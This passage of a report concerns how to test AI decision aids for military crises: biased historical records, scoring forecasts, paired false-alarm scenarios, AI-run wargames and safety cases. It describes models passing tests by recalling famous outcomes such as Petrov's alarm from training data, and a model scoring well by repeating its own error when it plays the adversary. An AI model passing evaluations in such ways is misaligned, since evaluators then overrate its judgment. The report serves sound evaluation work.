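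Cautious estimates have a serious weakness. They protect against having too few cases, but not against having cases that people selected for reasons nobody wrote down. In the 1,000-crisis example, the record contains 310 strikes, which is plenty by the standards of such methods. A cautious estimate from those strikes would put the risk at no more than about 10 percent, well below the true 16 percent.

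Software that abstains when it has too few examples has the same limit. If coders had marked each crisis as stable or volatile, software that required more than 20 examples would give a figure for stable crises, which had 300 strikes, and abstain on volatile ones, which had only 10. Without the marks, it would count 310 strikes in a single kind of situation and never abstain. In a simulator whose true results they knew, Alif and colleagues hid whether patients had diabetes, and 44 percent of the comparisons their method classed as settled were wrong, compared with 7.5 percent when nothing was hidden. Hiding blood sugar as well reduced the errors to about 10 percent, so the error rate depends on which information is missing.

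Caution also makes software less useful. A peace offer that nobody has made before gets the same penalty as a strike that nobody has ordered, so the software would rarely suggest a new way out of a crisis. *DOLCE* (2025) notes more generally that a strategy chosen for its worst case need not be the best on average. ICU-Sepsis can't be used to measure this loss, because under both of its rules a rare treatment never turns out better than the best common one.

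In a hospital, death is clearly the worst outcome, but a commander may fear both a wider war and defeat. Software that assumed the worst about strikes but not about waiting would always advise waiting, even during a real attack.

### Why agreement with past decisions is a poor score

The easiest test is to replay old crises and count how often the software agrees with what people did. In the 1,000-crisis example, this would produce a strange ranking:

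| Software | Agreement with the commanders | Share of its strikes that lead to escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Never recommends a strike | 69% | No strikes |
| Copies the commanders' overall strike rate at random | 57% | 16% |
| Knows which crises are volatile, and strikes in all the others | 49% | 5% |

The best-informed software gets the lowest agreement score because it recommends strikes in 500 stable crises where commanders declined. It also has the lowest rate of escalation per strike. The agreement score can't be used to judge whether those extra strikes would be wise. Adl and Williams's comparison of language models with governments in the ICB records has a similar weakness.

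Experts can judge options that nobody took, but they are an imperfect substitute for the missing evidence. Kennedy's advisers disagreed widely about the risk in October 1962, and experts who had read the same incomplete history would have the same gaps in their knowledge. Their forecasts are still worth collecting, provided that testers keep the disagreements instead of reducing them to a single correct answer.

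Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, see this as a general problem in foreign policy, where nobody can observe what would have happened under a different choice and governments hide their intentions. They screened 79,954 papers and found only 12 that were relevant. They advise checking how a system reaches its conclusions and dividing its work into smaller tasks that testers can mark. For a decision aid, these tasks might include noticing that two warnings come from the same faulty computer, or listing a private concession among the options. Testers can mark these without knowing how a war would have gone, but passing them all would not prove that the system's overall judgment was sound.

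### Tests built around what is missing

False alarms are a good subject for tests because testers can decide in advance whether the attack in a scenario is real. They could write scenarios in pairs that differ in one fact. In both versions, a satellite reports five missiles and the radars detect nothing, but in the first there are no missiles, and in the second an enemy has disabled the radars. Software with a simple rule to discount unconfirmed warnings would pass the first version and fail the second. A good set of tests would also include a scenario in which two sensors share a fault and so appear to confirm each other.

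*WARBENCH* (2026) tests commercial language models in extreme military scenarios, partly to find where they overlook international law. Similar scenarios could test whether a model can detect bad evidence.

Tests also need cases where refusal was right, but history offers few where we can be sure it was. Those few are famous, so a language model may answer them from its training data. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, the model playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model could likewise pass a test based on Petrov's alarm because his story was in its training data. Testers can change the names and dates, then add versions in which the correct answer is different. If the model dismisses the alarm in every version, it is probably repeating the known outcome.

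Single answers are unreliable, so testers need to run each scenario repeatedly with the options in different orders, as Jensen and colleagues did in their benchmark.

Testers need to score the software's forecasts separately from its recommendations. They could ask for the probability of escalation after each option before asking which option the software recommends. They would then choose an option at random, carry it out in a wargame, and let the other side respond. Choosing at random avoids the selection that distorts the historical record.

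A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, where escalation counts as 1 and no escalation as 0. A lower score is better. If 16 percent of strikes in the game led to escalation, a model that always forecast 6.8 percent would score 0.143, and one that always forecast 16 percent would score 0.134. The difference would be easy to overlook, even though the first model's forecast was less than half the real rate. Testers should also compare the average forecast with the rate of escalation separately for each kind of action, because opposite errors could cancel out in an overall average.

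Finally, testing has to include people using the software. The European Leadership Network recommends wargames to find out how AI might influence nuclear decisions. The Petrov-style student experiment did not test false reassurance. Researchers could tell some teams that a strike carries a 6.8 percent risk, tell others that the record is consistent with any risk from 2.1 to 71.1 percent, and give the rest no figure. If teams given the range were no more careful than teams given the single number, displaying uncertainty would do little good.

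### Can AI games calibrate AI?

Human players are expensive, but League and Dawson argue that controlled games between AI players could provide much of the missing evidence about how AI behaves. A researcher can fix the model and the scenario, change one rule at a time, and play hundreds of games in hours. League and Dawson propose first testing whether explicit goals or a fixed menu of moves causes escalation, which they think would take only a few hundred runs.

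Panda and Reddie call it a category error to treat games played entirely by language models as wargames, because wargames exist to study how people think. League and Dawson agree that such games reveal more about models than about human wars. But the model is the right thing to study for a developer who wants to know how its advice changes with its instructions.

The games are much less convincing as a check on forecasts. League and Dawson acknowledge that running a biased model repeatedly only measures its bias more precisely. Researchers must therefore compare the results with something outside the model, and there is no nuclear war to use for that comparison. If the same model forecasts the adversary's response and then plays the adversary, it could make the same error both times and get an excellent score. For example, it could forecast too much restraint and then show too much restraint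 when playing the adversary.

There is some evidence that AI adversaries have this kind of flaw. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report from George Mason University's National Security Institute on an Arctic wargame for defense attachés, warns that AI adversaries can behave too rationally and underrepresent leaders' psychology and political volatility. Using several models as opponents would help, but models trained on similar writing may share the same errors.

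In *Shall We Play a Game? Language Models for Open-ended Wargames*, Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 unclassified studies of AI in wargames. They expect AI to surpass human experts at strategic planning one day, and argue that more research is needed to make it safe and explainable because it could influence major decisions. Even a model that won most of its games could wrongly predict how a particular government would react to a strike.

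### Making the case to someone outside

Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power often have to write a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A safety case for a decision aid would have to state which crises the data cover, what the developers assumed about refused options, how the forecasts scored, and what happened when officers used the software. An outside reviewer could then challenge a specific assumption, which is hard to do when given only a risk figure.

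Reviewers of a decision aid would have less evidence to work with than arms inspectors do. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe how inspectors measured neutron emissions to distinguish a missile banned by treaty from an identical-looking one that was allowed. They say that no comparable method can detect an AI system's harmful behavior before it happens, and that research into the inner workings of neural networks has not yet produced conclusive evidence that experts would generally accept.

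A safety case also needs a limit on acceptable risk, and developers have an interest in setting it high. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) accuses AI companies and some AI safety organizations of replacing established safety methods with vague alternatives that lower the standard for military use. Someone other than the developer should therefore set the limit before the results are known. If officials would accept a 10 percent risk of escalation from a strike, the recorded rate of 6.8 percent would pass. But if the developer had to allow for the crises in which a strike was refused being up to twice as dangerous, the upper estimate would be 11.4 percent, which is above the limit.
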